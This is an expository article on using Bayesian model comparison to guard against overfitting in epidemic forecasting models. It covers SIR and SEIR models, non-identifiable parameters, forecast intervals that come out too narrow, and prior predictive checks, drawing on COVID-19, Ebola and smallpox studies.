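# Guarding against overfitting in forecasting models with many parameters and little data: Bayesian model comparison

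## Forecasting models, their parameters and the data that fix them

Bayesian model comparison is a method for choosing between forecasting models. It weighs how closely each model fits the data against how much freedom its parameters give it to fit them. Forecasters use it as one guard against overfitting, which happens when a model follows past data too closely and then forecasts badly.

A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns a record of past events into probabilities for future ones. Its parameters are the numbers that the equations leave unspecified, such as how fast a disease passes from person to person. Modellers can look up some of these but have to estimate the rest from the data, and a short or patchy record can determine only a limited number of them. This problem is common in epidemic modelling, because governments want forecasts when an outbreak has produced only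 a few weeks of counts, and modellers can always add another real feature of the disease to the model.

### The SIR and SEIR models

Epidemic forecasters often use compartment models, which divide a population into groups and set the rates of movement between them. The standard starting point is the SIR model, with three groups: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). If N is the whole population, then

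$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

The infection rate β is the number of contacts a person has per day, multiplied by the chance that a contact between a susceptible and an infectious person transmits the disease. A fraction I/N of all contacts are with infectious people, so each susceptible person's daily risk of infection is βI/N. People recover at rate γ, so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly, the rates never change and recovered people stay immune.

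*Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues, 2020) fits these equations to a 1978 influenza outbreak at a British boarding school. One infected boy started it, and 512 of the 763 pupils fell ill. The data are fourteen daily counts of boys in bed, from 22 January to 4 February. These were enough to estimate β at 1.73 and γ at 0.54 per day, which give an R₀ of about 3.2 and an average infectious time of 1.8 days.

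In the SIR model a person who catches the disease can pass it on at once. The SEIR model puts a fourth compartment, exposed (E), between S and I, for people who have caught the disease and are not yet infectious:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - aE, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = aE - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

The one new parameter is the incubation rate a, and people spend 1/a days in E on average.

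Adding a compartment for people who are exposed but not yet infectious can change a forecast considerably. In *Inference, prediction and optimization of non-pharmaceutical interventions using compartment models*, the Cambridge report that introduced the PyRoss software library, Adhikari, Bolitho and colleagues (2020) simulated a lockdown on day 21 in an SIR model and in an SEIR model, which has this extra compartment. They set the infection probability per contact to 0.016 in the SIR model and 0.027 in the SEIR model so that both epidemics grew at about the same speed before the lockdown. The two curves were similar until then, but afterwards the number of infectious people in the SEIR model kept rising for roughly the incubation time, as people already exposed became infectious. Counts from before the lockdown would therefore have given a forecaster little reason to prefer either model,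 even though the choice affected the forecast for the weeks after it.

### From data to parameters to a forecast

For any pair of values β and γ, the SIR equations give one exact curve, but real counts scatter around it. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore centred a probability distribution on the curve (the negative binomial, a standard choice for counts) and added a parameter φ for the amount of scatter. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under the model for stated parameter values. To calculate it for the school with β = 1.73 and γ = 0.54, one solves the equations for the expected number of boys in bed on each day, finds the probability of each day's observed number, and multiplies the fourteen probabilities together. A pair that puts the peak a week late has a likelihood close to zero.

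The *prior* is the probability distribution over the parameters before the data are taken into account. For β at the school it was a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at zero, which left a chance of only about 2.5% that β was above 4. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the distribution after the data:

$$P(\theta \mid Y) = \frac{P(Y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(Y)},$$

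where θ stands for all the parameters and Y for the data. The denominator is the model evidence, a mere scaling constant as long as there is only one model to consider. After fourteen days of bed counts, 95% of the posterior for β lay between 1.63 and 1.84. The prior had spread the same probability over a range nearly twenty times as wide.

A forecast needs one more step, because several parameter values usually remain plausible. The *posterior predictive distribution* averages the model's predictions over all of them, each weighted by its posterior probability:

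$$P(Y_{\text{new}} \mid Y) = \int P(Y_{\text{new}} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid Y)\,d\theta.$$

In practice the forecaster draws a set of parameter values from the posterior, runs the model forward, and repeats this some thousands of times.

Suppose someone had tried this at the school on the fourth day. Nearly all the boys are still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second SIR equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. The early counts therefore constrain the difference β − γ, which is 1.19 per day at the values fitted later, but constrain β and γ individually very little. The pair β = 1.39, γ = 0.20 produces the same early growth. But the SIR equations put the peak of an epidemic at a share 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀ of the population, which is about 250 boys in bed at the values fitted later and about 440 for this pair. A posterior predictive distribution on day four would cover both outcomes.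 A plug-in forecast, which uses only the best-fitting pair, would give only one peak.

At the school, another ten days of the same counts were enough to settle the question, but more of the same data does not always help. Grinsztajn and colleagues then modelled the first COVID-19 wave in Switzerland from daily reported cases, adding an exposed compartment and a reporting rate, the probability that an infection appears in the statistics. They ran their sampling program four times from different starting points, and two runs gave an incubation time of about half a day, compared with published estimates of five to six days. They concluded that the case counts alone could not determine the incubation time, and gave it a prior centred on six days.

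Most runs then put the reporting rate implausibly low, between 0.3% and 0.8%. That would have meant that all of Switzerland had caught the virus by July, whereas antibody surveys in Geneva suggested that roughly a tenth of the population there had caught it by May. The estimates were so low because cases had fallen, and in this model they could fall only when the virus ran out of susceptible people. So the team added the lockdown, with three parameters for its strength, speed and delay. The reporting rate stayed at 0.3–0.4%, and the posteriors of the three new parameters looked almost the same as their priors because the case counts held next to no information about them. Once the model also had to match a survey in which 83 of 775 people tested had antibodies, the reporting rate came out at 3.3% and the lockdown's cut in transmission at 73%. Modellers call a parameter non-identifiable when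 different values fit the available data equally well. The same parameter can be non-identifiable with one set of data and quite well determined with another, as the Swiss case shows.

### How compartments and parameters multiply

Modellers have good reasons for adding detail. Adhikari and colleagues used an SIR model with age groups to calculate R₀ for three countries, assuming the same seven-day infectious period and the same infection probability per contact, which β now denotes. They got 82β for the United Kingdom, 119β for Italy and 136β for India. The differences come entirely from each population's age structure and who meets whom, and they are large enough that the same restrictions could end an epidemic in one country and fail in another.

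To bring in age, the modeller splits every compartment into bands and replaces even mixing with a contact matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the average number of people in band j whom a person in band i meets per day. A susceptible person in band i then becomes infected at the rate

$$\lambda_i = \beta \sum_j C_{ij} \frac{I_j}{N_j}.$$

With sixteen bands the matrix has 256 entries. Modellers usually take these from contact surveys, because no epidemic record could supply them. Interventions also enter the model through this matrix. PyRoss splits it into contacts at home, at work, at school and elsewhere, and multiplies each part by a factor that can vary over time. Closing the schools sets the school factor to zero, and a full lockdown leaves only the home contacts. If the reduction in work contacts is unknown, the work factor is one more parameter to estimate.

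Disease stages add their own parameters. The table follows the parameter lists that Adhikari and colleagues give for increasingly detailed models. In these lists, only the share of infected people who never develop symptoms varies by age. The counts exclude the contact matrix and its factors.

| Model | What it adds | Compartments, one age group | Compartments, 16 bands | Parameters, one age group | Parameters, 16 bands |
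|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | | 3 | 48 | 2 | 2 |
| SEIR | exposed stage | 4 | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| SEIIR | infections with and without symptoms | 5 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| SEAIIR | infectious stage before symptoms | 6 | 96 | 6 | 21 |
| SEAIIRQ | testing and quarantine | 7 | 112 | 10 | 25 |

Another model in the same report includes hospital admission, intensive care and death. It has four fractions that vary by age, so with sixteen age bands it needs 64 values, not counting any rates.

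A model's number of parameters does not always rise as fast as its number of compartments. Splitting the infectious compartment into k successive stages, each of which people leave at the rate kγ, keeps the average infectious time at 1/γ and makes the spread around that average more realistic. This adds k − 1 compartments but only one parameter, k. The number of values that the modeller has to estimate from the data is therefore a better guide to how much data a model needs than the number of compartments.

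Models used in practice quickly become large. Li, Turk and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Bayesian inference of fully stochastic epidemiological models with applications to COVID-19*, modelled England and Wales with sixteen age bands and eight disease classes, or 128 compartments. They estimated 46 or 47 parameters, depending on the model variant, from ten weeks of death records. They wrote that a model with far fewer parameters would probably have fitted about as well, and that they partly wanted to test whether their method could handle a model of this size. Where the deaths barely constrained a parameter, its estimate stayed close to the prior and so rested mainly on expert judgement.

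### Overfitting and the forecaster's question

A model overfits when its parameters fit accidents of the data instead of the process that produced the data. If the school model has a separate infection rate for each of the fourteen days, it can match almost every count, including one that was high because two boys had ordinary colds. But this excellent fit gives no basis for predicting the rate on the fifteenth day.

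In May 2020, in the middle of the first COVID-19 wave, Adhikari and colleagues wrote that overfitted models, with parameters that the data leave unconstrained, are liable to be "precise but inaccurate forecasters", especially when data are scarce. Such a model forecasts a narrow range that does not contain the true value. They also argued, using an imaginary country called Simulana, that fairly simple compartment models can forecast adequately under the same conditions.

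Adhikari and colleagues' example of a model with many parameters was CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulation that helped move British policy towards suppressing the virus in March 2020. Unlike a compartment model, it follows simulated individuals through households, schools, universities and workplaces. Adhikari and colleagues estimated that it had over 600 parameters, many of them hard to account for even after setting aside the geographical and social inputs. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, found 940 in the input files of the public version, counting every entry of a list as a separate parameter. Many of these, such as the numerous vaccination settings, played no part in the COVID-19 runs. Preliminary tests identified the 19 parameters to which the output was most sensitive, and three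 of those accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. The raw total therefore overstates the problem somewhat, but 19 uncertain inputs are still a lot to estimate from the early weeks of an epidemic. Adhikari and colleagues said they were not singling out CovidSim. They were concerned about any model with more parameters than the data can estimate, a risk they saw for "parameter-rich, data-poor models in any field of science".

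A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. In *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest*, a 2020 article, a model with extra transmission parameters produced outbreaks much like those of a simpler one. But reasonable changes to the extra parameters made its curves differ more from one another than their average differed from the simpler model's curve. The article recommends using the simpler model to set policy. That is sound when nothing is available to fix the extra parameters, but it can't be a general rule, because the lockdown simulation shows what a forecaster loses by leaving out the exposed stage.

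A feature of a disease can be real even when the data are too limited to justify a parameter for it. COVID-19 has an incubation period, but Swiss case counts could not support a parameter for it without a prior based on outside knowledge. Adhikari and colleagues wanted modellers to add compartments only as far as the data justify, and to have a way of noticing when they have added too many. A forecaster choosing between an SIR and an SEIR model with one series of counts therefore has to ask whether the data available so far justify the extra compartment, and the answer may well change from no in March to yes in May.

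## Why added detail gives narrow but wrong forecasts

Suppose an outbreak kills 21, 40, 64, 88 and 104 people in its first five weeks, and a health ministry wants a forecast for week 9. Deaths have risen every week, but by a smaller percentage each time. Either growth is slowing down, or it is steady and chance has made it look slower. One equation covers both possibilities:

$$\ln(\text{deaths}) = a + bt + c(t^2 - 2) + \text{noise}, \qquad t = \text{week} - 3.$$

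The parameter a sets the level, b the growth rate and c the bend in the curve. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2, so about two thirds of counts fall within roughly 20% of the curve. Counting from week 3 and subtracting 2 from t² keep the bend separate from the level and the slope, so adding c doesn't change the best estimates of a and b.

Without c, the best fit is steady growth of 49% a week, and every observed count lies within one standard deviation of the fitted line. Extending the line gives about 600 deaths in week 9. With flat priors on a and b, the 95% interval runs from about 250 to 1,400.

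When c is included, its best-fit value is −0.079, and the curve passes within a third of a death of all five counts. The curve peaks between weeks 5 and 6 and falls to about 41 deaths in week 9. A plug-in forecast that allows only for the noise has a 95% interval of 28 to 60. Adding c improves the fit and makes the forecast much narrower, but the new interval does not overlap with the first one.

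But five counts do not determine c well. The standard deviation of its estimate is 0.2/√14, or 0.053, so zero is 1.5 standard deviations from the best fit. Within the five weeks the equation multiplies c by 2 at most, so an error of 0.053 in c shifts the curve by no more than 11%, which is well within the noise. In week 9 the equation multiplies c by 34, and the same error changes the forecast by a factor of six.

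To allow for this, the forecaster can give c a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, and average the forecast over the posterior. The variance of the logarithm of deaths in week 9 is then

$$0.2^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{6^2}{10}\right) + 34^2 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.19 + 3.27.$$

The first term covers the noise and the uncertainty in a and b. The second covers the uncertainty in c and accounts for 94% of the total. The 95% interval now runs from about 1 to 1,600.

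| Forecast for week 9 | Uncertainty included | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without c | noise, a, b | 600 | 250 to 1,400 |
| c fixed at −0.079 | noise | 41 | 28 to 60 |
| c fixed at −0.079 | noise, a, b | 41 | 17 to 96 |
| c averaged over its posterior | noise, a, b, c | 42 | 1 to 1,600 |

If the last row describes the forecaster's knowledge correctly, the nominal 95% plug-in interval of 28 to 60 has only about a 17% chance of containing the actual count. The width of the prior on c hardly affects these figures, but it strongly affects the model evidence.

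### Treating estimates as known values

The interval of 28 to 60 is narrow because it treats an estimate of c as if it were the true value. Chatfield (1998) noted in *Prediction Intervals* that the most common way to calculate an interval makes a similar assumption, taking the best-fitting model as given, and that the results tend to be too narrow. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a standard method for time series, contained only 71% to 87% of later outcomes. Such intervals usually allow for random error, but they can leave out uncertainty about the parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue.

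Similarly, epidemic modellers often estimate one or two parameters from the outbreak and set the others to published values. Elderd, Dukic and Dwyer (2006), in *Uncertainty in predictions of disease spread and public health responses to bioterrorism*, measured how much uncertainty this hides. They fitted an SEIR model to records of 13 historical smallpox epidemics, first with only R₀ and the noise uncertain, and then with every parameter uncertain. The posterior for R₀ was much wider in the second case.

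Elderd and colleagues compared vaccinating a whole city of 10 million people with vaccinating only the contacts of known cases. Using estimates from Old World epidemics, they found that vaccinating only contacts would most likely lead to about 100,000 more deaths. When they included the uncertainty in all the parameters, they also found at least a 17% chance that it would lead to at least 200,000 more. A planner who had only the most likely figure would not have known about that risk.

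Early estimates of R₀ for COVID-19 had the same weakness. Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, examined seven studies published between 23 and 26 January 2020, and found that many were too confident. They compared the studies through a formula that approximates R₀ during exponential growth:

$$R_0 = (1 + \kappa r \bar{G})^{1/\kappa}.$$

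Here r is the daily growth rate, $\bar{G}$ is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes, and κ measures how much that time varies. One of the seven studies reported an R₀ of 3.8 with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 4.0, and Park and colleagues list single values for its other two inputs, a $\bar{G}$ of 7.6 days and a κ of 0.5. Together, these values imply a growth rate of about 0.25 per day. At the same growth rate, a $\bar{G}$ of 6 or 10 days, the ends of the range that another of the seven studies considered, gives an R₀ of 3.1 or 5.1, both far outside the reported interval.

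Fixing one parameter can also distort the estimates of the others. Raimúndez, Dudkin and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan demonstrates the limitations of publicly available case numbers*, fixed the number of people already exposed at the start of the data, which modellers seldom know reliably. The estimates of the other parameters changed with the number they chose, and for a range of choices the interval for the incubation rate was implausible. When a model has many such inputs, two groups can run identical models and still publish different forecasts, as *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* points out, and a policymaker has no way to choose between them.

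### Parameters that change the forecast but not the fit

In the five-week example the data constrain c a little, whereas data barely constrain a non-identifiable parameter. This does no harm if all the values that fit produce the same forecast, but often the forecasts differ.

Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, studied the problem with a model that divides people into four groups: susceptible, infectious with symptoms, infectious without symptoms, and recovered. They generated artificial data from the model itself, so its structure was correct for those data. They then tried to estimate the parameters from the numbers of symptomatic and recovered people, treating the number of infectious people without symptoms as hidden, as it largely was in the pandemic.

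Gallo and colleagues ran a least-squares search from 500 random starting points, and 65 of the runs matched the observed series to within 2.5%. On average, these 65 fits substantially overestimated the number of people infected without symptoms. The researchers then fitted the same data by Bayesian methods, with uniform priors on all the parameters. The model again matched the observed series but greatly underestimated the number of infections without symptoms.

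Averaging over a posterior is therefore not enough when the data contain little information about a parameter, because the posterior then depends mostly on the prior. Even a uniform prior on every rate in a model makes some numbers of hidden infections more probable than others. Gallo and colleagues expected priors based on medical studies to give better results, but noted that these may not exist early in an outbreak.

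They repeated the least-squares exercise with a more realistic nine-compartment model and official Italian data on four of the compartments: people isolating at home, people in hospital, detected recoveries and deaths. Of 500 fits, 40 matched these series to within 1.4%, yet the 40 fits gave very different histories for the five compartments without data. The team judged that so much uncertainty about infections without symptoms made the model questionable as a basis for choosing policies.

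Poorly determined parameters are not always a problem. In the four-compartment model, Gallo and colleagues changed the parameters by 30% in the direction that least affected the observed series. At two of the several settings they tried, the observed curves barely moved, so the data could not have determined the parameters. The hidden curves also barely moved at one of these settings but changed considerably at the other. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the undetermined parameters affect the quantity to be forecast, which formal identifiability tests can help establish.

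The same difficulty exists in very small models. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated an SIR epidemic with three unknowns: the infection rate, the recovery rate and the share of people susceptible at the start. The daily data had little noise, and the model was the right one. Even so, it took longer to estimate R₀ and the final size of the outbreak than the initial growth rate, which was clear early on. Taking 40 observations instead of 10 before the peak helped little. So when a forecast made in the first weeks of an outbreak gives a narrow range for its total size, much of that precision usually comes from assumptions about the parameters.

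### Understating the noise

A forecast can also be too narrow because the model treats the data as more exact than they are. A deterministic model, such as the SIR or SEIR equations, gives a single exact curve, so a forecaster who fits one has to treat every departure from the curve as a counting error. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, many modellers fitted such models to cumulative case counts.

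The usual fitting methods assume that errors in successive data points are independent, but errors in running totals are not. The running totals in the five-week example are 21, 61, 125, 213 and 317. If clerks record ten deaths too many in week 2, the totals for weeks 2 to 5 are all ten too high, but the fitting method treats them as four separate measurements. Adding up the counts also smooths out fluctuations, so the data seem to contain very little noise.

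King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested the effect on simulated outbreaks with a known R₀. They used a stochastic model, in which chance affects who infects whom, to generate 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels. They then fitted a deterministic model to the weekly counts and to the running totals. Both gave R₀ estimates that were about right on average, but the 99% intervals from the running totals were much narrower and contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

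Published work on the real epidemic shows the same pattern as the simulations. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling publications and found that the typical interval for R₀ was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts. The comparison is small, with eleven models in one group and five in the other.

Deterministic models also ignore chance in transmission, a fault that becomes worse the further ahead they forecast. A single traveller may start a new cluster or infect nobody, and the consequences multiply from week to week, so the range of possible outcomes should widen with time. King and colleagues compared two forecasts for Sierra Leone, one from a deterministic model fitted to running totals and one from a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts. The stochastic model gave a somewhat wider interval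 for R₀ and a much wider forecast range, which grew each week.

Ignoring chance can also make unnecessary parameters look necessary. *Noise Is Not Error* (2018) compares two models of Ebola growth in different counties, one deterministic and one stochastic but otherwise identical. The models gave nearly the same average growth rate, 0.62 and 0.59. In the deterministic model, the standard deviation of growth rates between counties was 0.16, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.25. In the stochastic model, which fitted better, it was 0.03, with an interval that reached down to zero. A modeller who used only the deterministic model would have had apparently strong grounds for giving each county its own growth rate, when most of the differences could have been due to chance.

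### Models with the wrong structure

A posterior measures uncertainty about a model's parameters, assuming the model is right. If the model is wrong, more data usually narrows the posterior around the parameter values that make the model fit best.

Extending the five-week example shows this. Suppose the bend is real, and deaths in weeks 6, 7 and 8 are 104, 89 and 65, as the fitted curve with c predicts. A forecaster who leaves out c and fits a straight line to the logarithms gets a 95% interval for weekly growth of 32% to 69% after five weeks, and 11% to 25% after eight. The three extra weeks have halved the uncertainty about b. But deaths fell by 27% in week 8, so the forecaster is now more confident and still wrong about the direction. The narrower interval alone doesn't reveal the mistake, but comparing the line with the data would, because the line gives 113 deaths for week 8 instead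 of 65.

Real cases are harder to spot, because a model with the wrong structure may fit well. The standard SEIR equations assume that a person's chance of leaving a compartment is the same every day, so some people stay infectious very briefly and others for a very long time. *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases* (2005) reports that replacing this assumption with a more realistic one changed estimates of R₀ considerably, and that the uncertainty from such choices may well exceed that from noise in the data. An interval for R₀ computed from only one version of the model doesn't account for the difference between the two.

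Simple models, like detailed ones, can therefore give confident but wrong answers. Raimúndez and colleagues fitted an SEIR model with an added compartment for deaths to the case numbers that Wuhan reported between 9 January and 9 February 2020. The model fitted the data well, but its 99% posterior interval for the average incubation period ran from 23 to 258 days, an elevenfold range that still lay far above the five to six days that other studies had found.

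The model's simplicity was only part of the problem. The case numbers also held too little information about the incubation period, so a posterior based almost entirely on them gave false confidence. Raimúndez and colleagues calculated intervals by another method, which holds one parameter at each possible value and checks how well the model can fit. Those intervals were broad and included realistic values. Adding priors from medical studies also brought the estimates into a plausible range.

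### The Simulana thought experiment

Adhikari and colleagues imagined a country, Simulana, that is much like the United Kingdom and whose epidemics CovidSim describes perfectly with one particular set of parameter values. Its government lets an epidemic run without restrictions. Simulana's modellers do not know the parameter values and have only the national totals of susceptible, infected and recovered people over time.

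The modellers fit an SIR model with five successive infectious stages and no age groups to the data up to the day when as many people are infected as are still susceptible. The model then predicts the rest of the epidemic reasonably well. Adhikari and colleagues suspected that CovidSim would not have done much better if the modellers had needed to estimate its parameters from the same totals, because three national series could not determine so many parameters. Even an exactly true model can forecast badly if the data do not determine its parameter values.

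That argument is sound, but the experiment tested only half of it. Adhikari and colleagues did not fit CovidSim to the Simulana data, so they had no CovidSim forecast to compare with the simple model's. They also did not calculate CovidSim's model evidence, which would have required a clearer list of its free parameters than they had. For the simple model, they showed only the best-fitting curve, so the experiment cannot show whether that model's intervals would have been the right width.

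The conditions were also favourable. By the time as many people are infected as susceptible, at least half the population has caught the disease, so the early weeks, when forecasting is hardest, are long past. The modellers knew the true number of infections, which no real country does. There was also no lockdown, and in the same report's simulations the SIR and SEIR forecasts diverged after a lockdown. Adhikari and colleagues accepted that the simple model's shortcomings would soon become clear with data divided by age or region. For such data, they expected a compartment model about as detailed as the data to do well, and thought it might still forecast better than CovidSim.

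### Carrying the uncertainty through

Added detail usually makes a forecast wider when modellers carry the uncertainty in every parameter through to the result, as happened when the five-week forecast included the uncertainty in c.

Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, examined this for models that users cannot check against data. They gave each parameter a range of possible values and measured the spread of the results. In more than two million artificial models, the spread tended to grow with the number of parameters and the strength of their interactions, meaning how much the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

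Puy and colleagues also compared three COVID-19 models. The simplest was an SIR model in which immunity fades, the next added vaccination, and the most detailed added different vaccination strategies. The most detailed model gave the widest range of results, especially for infections after day 80. The first two gave almost the same range, so an added compartment does not always increase the spread. Puy and colleagues objected to adding detail while neglecting the uncertainty in a model's inputs, which gives "illusory accuracy."

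Their comparison involves no fitting, so it describes the uncertainty before any data arrive. Fitting to data can change the result. Elderd and colleagues added a parameter that let people differ in their susceptibility to smallpox, and the 95% interval for R₀ in Old World populations narrowed from 5.0–15.3 to 5.4–10.4. The extra parameter hardly affected the comparison of vaccination policies, and they concluded that the simpler model was sufficient. They still expected models with tens or hundreds of parameters to be more uncertain, because a slightly better fit would not make up for the many extra unknowns.

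Real forecasts do not support a simple preference for small models either. Chretien and colleagues checked 22 Ebola models that assumed no change in the response to the epidemic, and 18 of them predicted too many cases. The number of parameters did not significantly predict a model's accuracy. Forecasts that included some way of restraining growth, such as a term that made transmission decline over time, had errors about 90% lower, after allowing for the date and length of the forecast.

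In the five-week example, c is a term of this kind. Leaving it out risks repeating the mistake of those 18 Ebola models, and fixing it at −0.079 gives a range of 28 to 60, which is narrower than the data support. The range of 1 to 1,600 is too wide for planning hospital beds, but it correctly shows the ministry that five weeks of death data are not enough to tell whether the outbreak is about to peak.

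## Choosing the candidate models and their priors

Bayesian model comparison ranks only the models a forecaster lists, so if the list is poor, the top-ranked model can still be wrong. Before computing any scores, the forecaster has to decide which data the models must explain, which models to list, and what prior to give each parameter, and check whether the data can determine those parameters. Every model must explain the same data, because the probability a model gives to daily cases, for example, can't be compared with the probability another gives to daily deaths. The forecaster should also write down the list before fitting any models, because someone who keeps adding models and adjusting priors after seeing the scores will eventually find a model that scores well by luck.

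### Building the list

The SIR model usually comes first. Adhikari and colleagues treat it as the null model, with which modellers must compare all others. Each later model should add one thing. If a model with both an exposed stage and a lockdown effect scores better than SIR, the forecaster can't tell which addition helped unless the list also contains SEIR without the lockdown and SIR with it.

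The list also needs models that explain the same pattern by a different mechanism. Cases can stop rising because fewer people are still susceptible or because people are meeting less. The first Swiss model allowed only for falling susceptibility, and its estimated reporting rate was implausibly low.

In *Fractional Order or False Memory*, Hossain and Alam (2026) show that a model comparison can mislead when it leaves out a plausible alternative. They studied SIR models with "memory", in which the rates of change depend on the whole history of the epidemic. A parameter called the order sets the strength of this effect. An order of 1 gives the ordinary SIR model, and lower orders give more memory. Many COVID-19 studies have interpreted a fitted order below 1 as a sign of memory. Hossain and Alam generated data from an ordinary SIR model in which transmission fell by half around day 40, then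 fitted the memory model with constant transmission. The best-fitting order was 0.80, with a log likelihood about 450 higher than that of order 1. A forecaster who compared only constant-transmission models would therefore have found strong support for memory, even though the simulated epidemic had none.

The program's time step can have a similar effect. When transmission stayed constant, one-day steps still gave a best order of 0.95, but with quarter-day steps the best order returned to 1. The forecaster should therefore solve every candidate model accurately enough that time-step errors can't decide the ranking.

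### Matching compartments to the data

For each split in a model, the forecaster should ask which data series would look different without it. In *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, Zhang, Ponce and colleagues (2021) built a nine-compartment model of COVID-19 in New York City. They found that data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths together determine the share of people with symptoms who go to hospital and the share of hospital patients who die. Without the admissions data, neither share can be determined.

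Deaths depend only on the product of the share of people with symptoms who go to hospital and the share of those patients who die. The model predicts exactly the same deaths when 40% go to hospital and 15% of those die as when 12% go to hospital and 50% of those die. More weeks of data on cases and deaths would never distinguish the two versions, though their forecasts of hospital admissions differ more than threefold.

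A compartment can be worth including even if nobody counts the people in it, as long as it changes the timing of something people do count. For example, nobody counts exposed people, but the exposed stage delays the fall in infections after a lockdown. Splitting infections into those with and without symptoms often has no such effect. Adhikari and colleagues note that data on the ratio between the two are hard to find, and that modellers can use a single infectious compartment instead.

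### The method of stages

The SIR model's constant recovery rate makes infectious times vary too much. With an average of seven days, 13% recover within the first day and 14% are still infectious after two weeks. The method of stages corrects this by splitting the infectious compartment into k steps, which people pass through in order:

$$\frac{dI_1}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - k\gamma I_1, \qquad \frac{dI_j}{dt} = k\gamma\,(I_{j-1} - I_j), \qquad I = I_1 + \dots + I_k,$$

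where j runs from 2 to k. The average infectious time stays at 1/γ, but its standard deviation falls to 1/(γ√k). With five steps and a seven-day average, the standard deviation falls from 7 days to 3.1. Only about one person in 1,200 now recovers within a day, and 3% are infectious after two weeks. The model needs no new rate, and if the modeller takes k from clinical data, there is nothing extra to estimate.

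The choice of k can change a forecast considerably. Adhikari and colleagues' lockdown simulation also included staged versions of the SIR and SEIR models, matched to the plain ones on early growth. The average infectious time was seven days in all four models, and the average time in the exposed stage was 2.72 days in the two that had one. The last two columns of the table are calculated with their formula for India, R₀ = 136β, because the published code loads Indian contact data.

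| Model | Exposed steps | Infectious steps | Infection probability β | R₀ | Cut in contacts needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | none | 1 | 0.0165 | 2.2 | 55% |
| SEIR | 1 | 1 | 0.0270 | 3.7 | 73% |
| SIR with stages | none | 32 | 0.0132 | 1.8 | 44% |
| SEIR with stages | 2 | 32 | 0.0188 | 2.6 | 61% |

The four curves separated after the lockdown. One reason is that the same early growth implies a different R₀ in each model, so the same cut in contacts has a different effect. Another is the time people take to recover. If a lockdown stopped all transmission, 24% of the infectious people in the plain SIR model would still be infectious ten days later, compared with well under 1% in the version with 32 steps.

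Silal, Little and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Sensitivity to model structure*, which compared simple and complex compartment models with and without policy interventions. Models with the same parameter values but different structures gave very different results, but after the team fitted them to data, the estimates depended little on structure. Silal and colleagues saw this as a possible argument for simple models, with complexity depending on the model's purpose. The lockdown simulation suggests a limit to that argument. Its four models agreed on early growth, the only thing they had been matched on, but disagreed about conditions that did not occur in the early weeks. A forecaster who has to predict the effect of a first lockdown should consider several structures even if they fit equally well.

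### Priors and the prior predictive check

A prior is part of the model. Two SEIR models with the same equations are different candidates if one has an incubation time of about six days and the other allows anything up to sixty. They give the observed data different probabilities, so the width of a prior can change a Bayes factor considerably.

It is hard to judge a prior by looking at the parameters one by one, because nobody has a strong opinion about, say, a dispersion parameter. People can judge an epidemic curve much more easily. A prior predictive check uses this by simulating data from the prior alone:

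1. Write down which results would be absurd, such as more patients than people.
2. Draw one value for each parameter from its prior.
3. Run the model with these values to get the expected counts.
4. Add random noise as the likelihood specifies, which gives one imaginary data set.
5. Repeat about a thousand times and see how many of the data sets are absurd.
6. If there are too many, find the prior or equation responsible, change it and start again.

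*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends the same check for psychology experiments. For a reading task, it gives times below 50 or above 2,000 milliseconds as examples of extreme values that are possible but implausible.

For the boarding school, Grinsztajn and colleagues set loose limits of 1 to 10 for R₀ and half a day to 30 days for the recovery time. Their priors for β and γ look reasonable separately, but together they give R₀ an 18% chance of being above 10 and a 7% chance of being below 1. One random draw, which they used to test their software, had β = 1.6 and γ = 0.033. These values imply an infectious time of 30 days and an R₀ of about 48, for a disease whose R₀ is usually between 1 and 2. Some simulations also had more boys in bed than the 763 at the school, but this happened because the negative binomial distribution has no upper limit, not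 because of the priors.

Grinsztajn and colleagues thought the priors were probably too wide but kept them because the data were informative enough to rule out the absurd values. That is reasonable for estimating β and γ but less safe for comparing models, because the evidence averages the likelihood over the whole prior, including values that produce absurd epidemics.

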